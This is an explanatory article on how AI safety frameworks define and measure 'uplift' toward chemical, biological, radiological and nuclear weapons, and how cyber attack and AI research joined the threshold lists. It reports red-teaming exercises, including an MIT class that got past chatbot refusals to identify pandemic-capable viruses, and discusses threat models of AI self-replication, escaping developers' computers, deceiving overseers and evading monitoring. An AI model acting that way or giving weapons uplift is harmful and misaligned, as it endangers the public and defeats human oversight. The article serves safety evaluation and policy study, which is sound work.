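# CBRN uplift in AI models: how it is defined, and how cyber attack and AI research were added

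## What is uplift, and what are CBRN weapons?

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model, compared with what they could do without it. The word appears mostly in the safety policies of companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and in experiments that test how dangerous those models are. Developers first applied it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, known together as CBRN. Between 2023 and 2025, developers and governments extended the term to cyber attack and to speeding up AI research.

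*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools already allow. "Marginal" is the most difficult part of this definition, because someone planning an attack already has search engines, textbooks and online forums, and only what the model adds to them counts as uplift.

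Leading organisations use "uplift" in contradictory ways, as Gipiškis and colleagues (2026) found in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, count any gain in human performance as uplift, harmful or not. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word for help to bad actors, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used it for changes between versions of a model. Gipiškis and colleagues prefer "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes a gain, and access to a model can also make no difference to people's performance or worsen it. Their objection is fair, but "uplift" remains in common use, and a study can still report an uplift of zero.

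### The four kinds of weapon

Chemical weapons cause harm through a chemical's toxicity. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that the treaty banning these weapons defines them by purpose. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its holder keeps it for a permitted use and in a quantity that fits that use. The organisation's examples range from chlorine to nerve agents such as sarin.

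Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins (poisons that living things produce) to harm people, animals or plants. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in *Biological weapons*, they generally combine an agent with a means of delivery, and the diseases they cause can cross borders. Toxins fall under both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties.

Radiological weapons expose people or places to radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind is the dirty bomb, which scatters the material with an ordinary explosive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes in its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* that most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill. Panic, contamination and a costly cleanup are more likely.

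A nuclear weapon uses a nuclear reaction to create an explosion. *Nuclear Weapon*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists effects including a blast wave, intense light, heat, radiation, and radioactive fallout that can land miles away. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, such an explosion is millions of times as powerful as that of a dirty bomb.

"CBRN uplift" therefore covers four rather different projects, so a finding about one kind of weapon is weak evidence about the other three. Researchers at Amazon tested one model on all four in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They asked participants to plan chemical, biological and radiological attacks with at least 100 casualties, but the nuclear scenario was about smuggling material across a border and involved no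 bomb-building.

### Why a test score is not uplift

The cheapest way to examine a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that the model answers by itself. Gipiškis and colleagues point out in their glossary that a benchmark score does not show that people who use the model will do better at anything.

A model can give expert answers and still add little, for several reasons. The user may be able to find the same information with a web search. The user may also not know what to ask, or be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gives this as a possible reason why novices in a laboratory trial completed no more of the main task sequence with AI than without it. Some of the work also requires manual skill, which is hard to convey in text. In the Amazon study, expert reviewers rated part of the model's instruction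 as expert-level for all four kinds of weapon, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons.

A benchmark can also understate the danger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that most benchmarks test a single answer to a single question, but a determined person can work with several models for hours, correcting and refining as they go.

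In red-teaming, testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises usually end once the harmful text appears, without checking whether a person could use the text or could have found it elsewhere.

### Four choices in every claim

A claim that a model gives uplift must specify who gets the help, the baseline for comparison, which part of the harmful project the help applies to, and how large an improvement over that baseline counts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, discusses much the same components in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*.

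The person might be a novice, a trained expert or a team in a state weapons programme. Novices get most of the attention, and the Forum reports that its members fully agree only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors. But studies define "novice" differently. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college course in a field such as microbiology or genetics, and excluded anyone who had finished a degree or minor in the life sciences. For the nuclear part, they set no minimum. Zhang and colleagues recruited some of their novices from English, philosophy and political science. Because the two papers use "novice" for such different people, their results are hard to compare.

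The baseline is whatever the person could use without the model under test. It can be today's internet, the tools of some fixed past year, or everything now available, including rival AI models. The last option measures marginal risk, which is how much releasing one more model adds to the existing risk. A model might seem dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 but unremarkable compared with a competitor's model from last spring. An internet baseline can also include AI help, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so Zhang and colleagues had their comparison group switch to a plain list of web links.

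A baseline also has to come from comparable people working under comparable conditions. Gipiškis and colleagues warn against treating an earlier measurement of the same participants as a separate comparison group. One of the Amazon study's two comparisons has this weakness. Some participants wrote a plan without the model one day and revised it with the model the next. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so part of any improvement may come from the second day's work.

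Gupta and colleagues divide a chemical or biological attack into steps: choosing an agent and a target, acquiring resources, producing the agent, turning it into a weapon, deploying it, and avoiding both injury and capture. They fixed the agent and target in advance and tested the rest. If every step is necessary and success at one does not affect the others, doubling the chance of success at one step doubles the chance for the whole project, unless another step has no chance of success. Help with one step can therefore matter enormously or not at all. This is also a reason to measure success at several points along a procedure, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends, rather than use a single yes-or-no test of whether uplift occurred.

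No ethical study can include the final steps of making a real weapon, so researchers use written plans or harmless stand-in tasks. It is largely unknown how well these predict whether someone could make a real weapon.

The policies describe the size of uplift with words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what these mean. Gupta and colleagues called a gain material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale in use (ten points on a scale from 0 to 100). They required this both for plans written from scratch with the model and for existing plans revised with it. The 10% threshold is a convention that isn't based on anything about weapons, but setting it beforehand prevents anyone from choosing a threshold after seeing the results.

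### The ratio and the difference

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a single figure for the size of the gap, the uplift ratio:

U = HAI / H

HAI is a human's performance with AI, and H is a human's performance alone. If HAI divided by H is 1, the model made no difference. A value of 5 means people did five times as well with the model, and a value below 1 means they did worse with it.

The ratio breaks down when the unaided person always fails. Suppose people with the model succeed 20% of the time. If they would succeed 10% of the time alone, U is 2; at 1% it is 20, and at 0.1% it is 200. As H approaches zero, U grows without limit, and at exactly zero there is no finite value, because nothing divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues write this case as infinity and treat it as a "novel-capability flag": the model has made possible something that the person could not do at all, which in their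 view calls for the closest scrutiny. (If the aided person always fails as well, the ratio is zero over zero and has no value of any kind.)

A small study can easily raise the flag by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues list one Anthropic trial with eight people in each group. If people could succeed 30% of the time unaided, a group of eight would still have no successes about 6% of the time. So zero successes in a small study does not establish that H is zero. The flag also does not distinguish an aided person who succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one who succeeds every time.

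The ratio also needs a scale with a true zero, where 0 means none of what is being measured. Vaccaro and colleagues overlook this when they call the ratio comparable across any kind of measure, including subjective quality scores. If reviewers score two plans 2 and 4 on a scale that starts at 0, the ratio is 2. If the same scale starts at 1, the plans score 3 and 5 and the ratio drops to about 1.7, although neither plan has changed.

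An invented example shows how the ratio and the plain difference can part ways:

| Group | Success alone | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 |
| Experts | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 1.25 |

Expected added harm should be estimated from the difference in success rates, not the ratio. In either group, the model adds 15 successes per 100 attempts. Multiplying that rate by the number of people who would try, and by the damage each success does, gives a rough estimate of the added harm. The ratio doesn't show how many successes the model adds. For example, a rise from one success in a thousand attempts to five in a thousand gives a U of 5 but adds only four successes per thousand attempts.

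The ratio suits questions about barriers because it shows how far the model changes what a given kind of person can do. By that measure the novices gained much more than the experts, which fits the common worry that AI will make expertise less necessary. But this result depends on counting successes. Counting failures reverses the order, since the novices' failure rate falls by a sixth (from 90% to 75%) and the experts' by more than a third (from 40% to 25%). Neither measure shows whether the model turns novices into experts. That requires comparing the success rates themselves, and novices with the model, at 25%, remain far below experts without it, at 60%.

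These choices can change a study's conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing studies to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a U of 5 as an example. Both groups in the table fall far below that, yet both exceed a ten-point threshold like the one in the Amazon study. If a study publishes both success rates, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

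### Three groups to compare

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring uplift with at least three arms, which are separate conditions for doing the same tasks. In the first, people work without the AI, using search engines, documentation and other ordinary resources. In the second, the AI works alone. In the third, people work with the AI through the sort of interface they would have in real life. Ideally, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, which makes the experiment a randomized controlled trial. Otherwise, the keenest AI users may end up in one group, and researchers will mistake a difference between people for an effect of the model.

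Comparing people with and without the model gives the uplift. The AI-alone arm is there to show what the person contributes, and whether the "assisted" result is just the model's own answer passed along. Vaccaro and colleagues define a second ratio for this, S, which divides the performance of human and AI together by that of the better of the two alone. Suppose the model in the invented example succeeds 40% of the time by itself. The novices' uplift is still 2.5, but S is 25 divided by 40, or about 0.6. They do better with the model than without it, but worse than the model does alone.

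Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices using them. In such cases, the measured uplift may underestimate future uplift, because users with more practice could get more out of the same model. An AI-alone arm is harder to arrange for laboratory work, because a person or machine has to handle the equipment.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Uplift matters outside research because developers base decisions on it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

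A framework is based on threat models, which describe who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to build one. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and work back to what the attacker would need, or start from something an AI model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. They usually combine the two.

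A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in the framework, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model or training it further. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released if the developer judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. The Frontier Model Forum presents capability thresholds as a compromise between two other kinds of limit. A limit on the probability of harm would be more direct, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check, but computing power is a poor measure of what the model can do.

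Anthropic's main CBRN threshold, as of May 2025, illustrates the four choices. The people were individuals or groups with a basic background in science or engineering, funding, and up to a year to spend. The baseline was the online resources available in 2023, and the steps were obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon. The threshold described the gap with the words "significantly assist" and gave no number.

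## Why were CBRN weapons the first test of a dangerous model?

The four kinds of weapon in Anthropic's threshold formed a group long before anyone tested a chatbot. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011), a critique of the term, recounts that the commission dealt with conventional arms and wanted to define which weapons fell outside its remit. So the grouping did not begin with a finding that the four work alike or do similar damage.

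For decades afterwards, people who spoke of weapons of mass destruction nearly always meant nuclear ones. The broader sense returned around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Military planners used NBC, for nuclear, biological and chemical. "CBRN" became popular in the United States around 1998, when officials were worried about terrorists, who might also use radioactive material.

The term "weapons of mass destruction" still has no agreed meaning. Enemark cites a survey by Seth Carus that found more than 40 definitions, some of which include high explosives and even cyber attacks. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, the US Defense and State departments use the term for nuclear weapons and a defined list of chemical and biological agents. The FBI also counts high explosives, and American prosecutors have brought weapons-of-mass-destruction charges over pipe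 bombs. "CBRN" is clearer because the abbreviation names the types of weapon it covers.

### OpenAI tests GPT-4

OpenAI used this vocabulary when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. It had begun recruiting outside experts to probe the unreleased model in August 2022, and more than 50 people took part. The weapons section of the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, describes how testers examined whether GPT-4 could give "proliferators" the information to develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI took its definition of proliferation from NATO. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, suggested that no Silicon Valley product launch had cited that definition before.

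The testers put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, then compared how long the research took. In some cases GPT-4 saved several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to quickly produce public but obscure information in a form that a non-expert could follow. It expected this to help mostly individuals and non-state groups without scientific training.

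This is already a rough uplift claim, since it includes a kind of person, a baseline, a step in the project and a gain measured in hours. But the evidence is weak because the testers chose the questions themselves, and many of them were specialists, unlike the untrained people the conclusion is about. OpenAI also did not say how many questions they tried or how much time they saved on average.

The testers also found that answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, and that longer answers were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI stressed that information is only one "ingredient" of a weapon, and that materials and equipment are often hard to get. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who tested the model for about ten hours, told Gaulkin, "I didn't think it was that scary." Kahn had mostly examined disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data, so this was a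 general impression of the weapons risk.

### An hour in an MIT classroom

The next widely cited evidence was much more alarming, but weaker. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described an exercise from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four non-scientists had one hour to get a range of chatbots, including GPT-4, to walk them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic.

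Within the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that scientists regard as potential pandemic threats and described how someone might obtain them. Two of the three groups met occasional refusals, which they got past, and the third met none.

Soice and colleagues concluded that once someone credibly identified an agent able to cause a pandemic, chatbots would put it within reach of many people, including some with little laboratory experience. They accepted that none of the four viruses was a very likely means of starting a pandemic on purpose, because non-scientists could not make the one that would certainly cause a pandemic if released, and the other three might well fail to spread widely. They also accepted that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process. But they thought the main protection was that nobody had publicly identified a more suitable virus.

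The exercise cannot support such a strong conclusion. It had no control group, so there is no way to tell how far the students would have got in an hour without chatbots. They could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes it even harder to isolate what the chatbots contributed. The students had already heard experts speak about biological risk, and instructors joined the groups. Nobody attempted any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this and described the exercise as qualitative, without repeated prompts or detailed records. They published anyway because they thought the results were worrying enough to justify action.

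They wanted independent specialists to test any new model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. They also proposed that developers remove the most dangerous publications from training data. They estimated that these made up less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research. Finally, they proposed that companies that make custom DNA screen every order.

### Anthropic's red-teaming and the Senate hearing

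Anthropic had meanwhile run a longer exercise, spending more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts who tried to draw harmful biological information from its model. The experts used a version without the monitoring that protected the public one. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on 26 July, reported that models could sometimes produce accurate and detailed knowledge at an expert's level. This was infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas studied, and there were signs that larger models were more capable.

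Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with internet access alone, and could let that person do things they otherwise couldn't. The company thought both effects were probably small at the time, but growing fast enough to become a real danger within two or three years. It withheld the details as too sensitive to publish, which is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders can't check the company's judgement without them.

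Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the same argument to a US Senate subcommittee the day before. In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei said that certain steps in misusing biology require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. He said AI systems could already fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from recent progress, he saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all of them in two to three years.

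OpenAI had described a model that finds public information faster, but a patient person could find the same information without it. Amodei's claim went further, because he was describing knowledge that no amount of searching would turn up. If he is right, a person with the model could have a very large advantage over a person with only the internet.

The forecast itself had less evidence behind it. Amodei supported it by citing growth in the number of chips, their speed and the efficiency of training methods. These are good reasons to expect more capable models in general, but they don't show that a model can learn these particular missing steps. Anthropic eventually reported that it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would "uplift people with basic STEM backgrounds" who tried to develop CBRN weapons. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)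 This report fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because being unable to rule out uplift is much weaker evidence than observing it.

Amodei's evidence was also about biology alone. He only suspected that something similar might be possible for chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse. Later in the testimony, he gave top priority in testing to biology, cyber systems and radiological materials, which added radiological materials and left out chemical and nuclear misuse. So in mid-2023, Anthropic had studied one of the four CBRN fields in depth and was reasoning by analogy about the others.

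### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

All four CBRN fields appeared together on 19 September, when Anthropic (2023) issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Its example of misuse was an AI system "helping individuals create CBRN or cyber threats". In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that some of the CBRN fields would become more or less relevant for testing over time.

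Under the policy, a model would cross the misuse threshold if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, by spreading capabilities, lowering costs or making new methods of attack possible. Anthropic had in mind events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold did not name CBRN, but the required safeguards included testing for it. Before releasing a model above the threshold, Anthropic would have world-class experts try to get seriously dangerous help from the version with safeguards, at a minimum on extreme CBRN risks and cybersecurity. It could release the model only if they failed. Work on the evaluations began with biological weapons.

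The baseline was the risk that already came from sources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each developer excuses its own dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. The policy also suggested controlled experiments. Researchers would divide people with skills like those of real attackers into groups with and without the model, and measure "the delta of success between them".

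### When did people start calling it uplift?

Developers now call that "delta" uplift, but in 2023 they described it in other ways. OpenAI wrote about research time saved, and in its July post Anthropic called for experiments to measure the "speedup" over a search engine.

The earliest use of "uplift" found for an AI model is in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which reported "mild uplift" from GPT-4 in January 2024. Earlier uses may well exist, since specialists had by then been working on the problem for about a year. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum that Gryphon had worked with AI developers since February 2023, and that this work included controlled experiments.

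OpenAI's study listed the MIT exercise among earlier work showing that models could give out information relevant to biological threats. But one of the study's design principles was to measure risk as an improvement over existing resources, which the MIT exercise had not done. The word "uplift" was still new enough for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) to put it in quotation marks.

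### Why this frame won

Anthropic said it focused early on biological weapons because the consequences could be so bad. Soice and colleagues made the same point by noting that COVID-19 had killed at least 20 million people, considerably more than a large nuclear device would kill in a major city. Weapons were still not an obvious starting point for developers of general-purpose chatbots. Anthropic later called it "striking" that every frontier developer's safety framework refers to biological risk, given that the models are generalists.

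CBRN weapons came first because the risk seemed near as well as severe. Some people at the time feared that AI systems might one day escape human control, which would be at least as severe but seemed further off, while biased or false output was already happening. The weapons risk fell between the two. In spoken testimony, reported by Bloomberg in *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), Amodei said that dangers of this middle kind posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

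Governments were also better prepared for this subject than for most worries about AI. The NATO definition that OpenAI borrowed refers to existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States had export controls, and their security agencies employed people who had spent their careers on these threats. Politicians didn't need persuading that a nerve agent in the wrong hands was dangerous, whereas people disagree about what counts as bias or misinformation. Anthropic said that governments are "naturally familiar" with the area, and it briefed US officials on its findings.

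The focus on CBRN weapons also depended on a belief that a lack of knowledge is a large part of what holds attackers back, because otherwise a model that produces text can add little. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argued that it is. According to the paper, a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can combine many sources, adapt the result to a beginner and raise points that the user did not know to ask about, which could help small groups get past important bottlenecks. The paper gave the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had tried and failed to make biological weapons, though it acknowledged that a lack of knowledge was not the only reason the cult failed.

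Specialists disputed this belief from the start. John Burden, who studies the evaluation of AI systems at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin that research might not be the biggest obstacle, though a model that shortens it was still a worry. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks thought GPT-4 offered little help with the stages after acquiring materials. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* likewise held that information is not enough without the ability to make and deliver an agent. It added that existing studies had not evaluated whether general-purpose models help malicious actors with practical laboratory work. The importance of knowledge was therefore a plausible hypothesis in 2023, with very little direct evidence to support it.

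Researchers could at least test for CBRN uplift with a controlled experiment, whereas they had no comparably simple experiment for whether a future AI system would deceive its makers. Amodei told the Senate that long-term risks are abstract and hard to make policy for, and that it might be best to approach them through more imminent ones "that serve as practice for them". Anthropic made a similar case in its July post, where it expected the methods to carry over to dangers such as deception. CBRN testing was therefore partly practice for studying other risks. This is a sensible way to build a new field, although the ease of testing a danger is little evidence of how likely it is.

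### Do the four weapons belong together?

Enemark wanted to abandon "weapons of mass destruction" altogether. The argument concerns nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and predates the debate about chatbots. These weapons differ in how people make them, in how much harm they do and in what defends against them, so a single name invites bad policy. Enemark's historical cases show how widely the harm varies:

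| Event | Weapon | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Nuclear | 68,000 |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Chemical, together with conventional | Up to 5,000 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Chemical | 13 |
| Accidental anthrax release, Soviet Union, 1979 | Biological | About 70 |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Biological | 5 |

Conventional bombing has killed far more people than most kinds of CBRN weapon. Enemark puts the deaths from one night of firebombing in Tokyo in March 1945 at 100,000. Protective equipment and evacuation can reduce the toll of a chemical attack, and doctors can treat some of the diseases that a biological attack might spread. No comparable measure can reduce the immediate effects of a nuclear explosion. For these reasons, Enemark regards nuclear weapons as the greatest threat and thinks that grouping chemical weapons under the same name greatly exaggerates their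 danger.

But the record of biological attacks is a poor guide to the worst case. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the main fear about AI is of diseases that do. Enemark accepts that a biological attack could in theory kill on a very large scale, but considers this the least likely outcome. Published estimates do little to settle the question. In an influential 1993 report, the US Office of Technology Assessment suggested that anthrax could kill more people than a hydrogen bomb, based on what the office called "somewhat arbitrary assumptions".

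The weapons also differ in the obstacles an attacker faces, and for uplift these differences matter even more than the differences in harm. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which states guard closely and a model can't supply, so better knowledge of the other steps barely improves a small group's chances. For biological weapons, practical laboratory skill is a major obstacle, and how much of it a model can teach is an open question.

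The weapons could therefore rank very differently by uplift than by destructive power. Nuclear weapons are the most destructive, but they may be where an AI model adds least to a small group's chances. Biological weapons are the most plausible candidate to rank high on both, which supports the decision to begin with them.

The case for the shared label is mostly practical. Security agencies already used it, so developers could approach them with a familiar problem and draw on specialists in all four fields. It also gave companies and governments a common list. The commitments that leading developers made at the White House in July 2023 included biosecurity among the main risks, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the full CBRN grouping that October. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the label, because biological weapons have their own treaty and experts and might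 have drawn the same attention on their own. The confusion among US agencies over "weapons of mass destruction" also shows that people can use the same term for decades without agreeing on what it covers.

Even so, the CBRN label does little harm as a list of subjects to examine, as long as developers examine each one on its own. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic planned to identify the likely attackers, dangerous capabilities and tests for each field separately. But if a developer announces a single CBRN verdict, readers cannot tell which of the four kinds of weapon the evidence is about.

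## How did cyber attack and AI research join the list, and what was dropped?

In 2023, developers and governments listed cyber attack as a danger alongside CBRN weapons. AI research mostly appeared on those lists as part of the worry that an AI system might copy itself and escape human control. Developers gave AI research its own threshold in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI also dropped other dangers from its list.

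The broadest early list appeared in May 2023, when Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test their models for nine dangerous capabilities. The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which had yet published a safety framework.

Acquiring weapons was one of the nine capabilities. The others were cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, long-range planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. A model capable of self-proliferation could break out of the computers it runs on, earn money and rent more computing power. AI development covered a model that could build new AI systems or adapt existing ones for dangerous tasks. It also covered an assistant that made the people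 building such systems much more productive, which amounts to AI research uplift.

Most of the other entries described capabilities to look for in a model, with no baseline for comparison. Later documents addressed how much each capability would add to what people could already do.

### What governments named in 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to test new models before release for whether they could "lower barriers to entry" for biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or help find and exploit weaknesses in software. The list left out nuclear weapons without explanation.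 The companies also agreed to examine whether models could control physical systems or "self-replicate", and whether they caused social harms such as discrimination.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed in October. The text in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large, broadly trained model that performs very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

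- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The CBRN example is an uplift claim because it concerns what a model adds for a particular kind of person. The cyber example mentions no person, and a model could satisfy it by doing the work alone. A model met the definition regardless of its developer's safeguards, so the order classified models by what they could do, not by how safely companies released them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

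In November 2023, countries at a UK summit signed the Bletchley Declaration. In passages quoted by Out-Law News, they said they were "especially concerned" about AI's risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They also mentioned unintended problems with controlling AI.

All three government texts include cyber attack in their lists, but none includes speeding up AI research. The closest items are self-replication and evading human control.

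### OpenAI's four categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The company would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, both with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if its ratings with safeguards were all medium or below, and could continue developing it only if they were all high or below.

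OpenAI described the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. This helps to explain why it included autonomy, even though acting without supervision harms nobody in itself. OpenAI considered autonomy a prerequisite for a model to improve itself, acquire resources or copy itself out of the company's computers.

The categories used the same four ratings but measured different things. A low CBRN rating meant that the model was about as useful as a baseline of textbooks and search engines. A medium cyber rating meant that it made attackers more productive, for example with more than "2x time saved" on key tasks, which is close to an uplift ratio of 2. For persuasion, OpenAI compared the model's output with human work, from a low-quality article at the bottom of the scale to a "country-wide change agent" at the high level. For autonomy,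 it looked at what the model could do by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that the levels were speculative and expected to refine them.

AI research was already prominent in this system, but only as part of autonomy. A model would rate high if it could carry out open-ended machine-learning work that was a significant step towards improving itself. It would rate critical if it could survive and replicate in the outside world, escape from OpenAI's computers, or conduct AI research with no human help. OpenAI's example of the last was finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing. OpenAI feared that such a model could start an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next.

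A single autonomy rating, like a single CBRN verdict, combined risks that call for different tests and precautions. "Critical" could describe a model running covertly on rented servers or a model that did excellent research under supervision at OpenAI.

### Why cyber attack was an easy addition

The reasons for adding cyber attack resembled those for CBRN weapons. OpenAI wrote in its beta framework that few people have the skill to carry out an attack, and that they generally learn it from experience. A model that could replace a professional, or make one faster, would increase the number or quality of attacks. Google DeepMind reasoned similarly in its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024. It wrote that the most serious attacks, such as those on critical national infrastructure, require significant expertise and effort, and that a model could help an amateur overcome this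 barrier.

Google DeepMind also had a reason for adding cyber attack that has no close parallel in biology. People with limited expertise can already attack poorly defended organisations, and a model that automated these attacks would make them much cheaper and allow attackers to run them at scale. The harm would come from the number of attacks rather than from anyone gaining a new ability. A model can carry out much of a cyber attack, as well as advise on it, because the work needs no laboratory or rare material.

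Cyber skill is dual-use, meaning that it serves both good and harmful ends. The White House commitments said that such capabilities could help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system", but made no similar allowance for help with weapons. Biological knowledge is also dual-use, but the overlap is unusually close in software, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws and differ only in what they do after finding one. A developer therefore has good reason to keep the skill in its models, but needs a way, such as a capability threshold, to decide when it has become strong enough to restrict who may use it.

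Cyber uplift is also easier to measure than biological uplift. Researchers can build a practice network, let a model attack it, and check whether the attack worked. They can repeat the test cheaply with every new model. Biological studies have to rely on written plans and harmless substitutes for dangerous agents.

Finally, a model that is good at hacking could defeat the precautions against every other danger. In 2023, OpenAI mentioned its own infrastructure as a possible target. In its 2025 revision of the framework, it added that a capable, autonomous model might get past the closed test environments and monitoring that constrain it, and so compromise the company's ability to track all other risks.

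Cyber attack has since become more prominent. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, calls for a classified testing process to identify "covered" frontier models by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had cyber abilities at the company's highest level.

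### From self-replication to AI research

Self-replication was much more prominent in 2023 than it is now. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy included a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation". In 2024, Google DeepMind had a version of this threshold for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run extra copies on rented hardware. Google DeepMind was concerned that people could misuse such a model in many ways, and that a lack of resources would do little to limit the misuse.

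Anthropic gave up its self-replication threshold in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, but had come to believe that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3, its next tier of safeguards. Self-replication became a "checkpoint" instead. If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but those safeguards would no longer apply automatically.

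Anthropic had decided only that a provisional threshold was too low for the response it triggered, not that self-replicating AI was harmless.

In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research. A model that could significantly advance AI development might bring progress so fast and unpredictable that the company could not evaluate new risks in time. Anthropic also saw this ability as a possible early warning that models would soon automate research in other fields.

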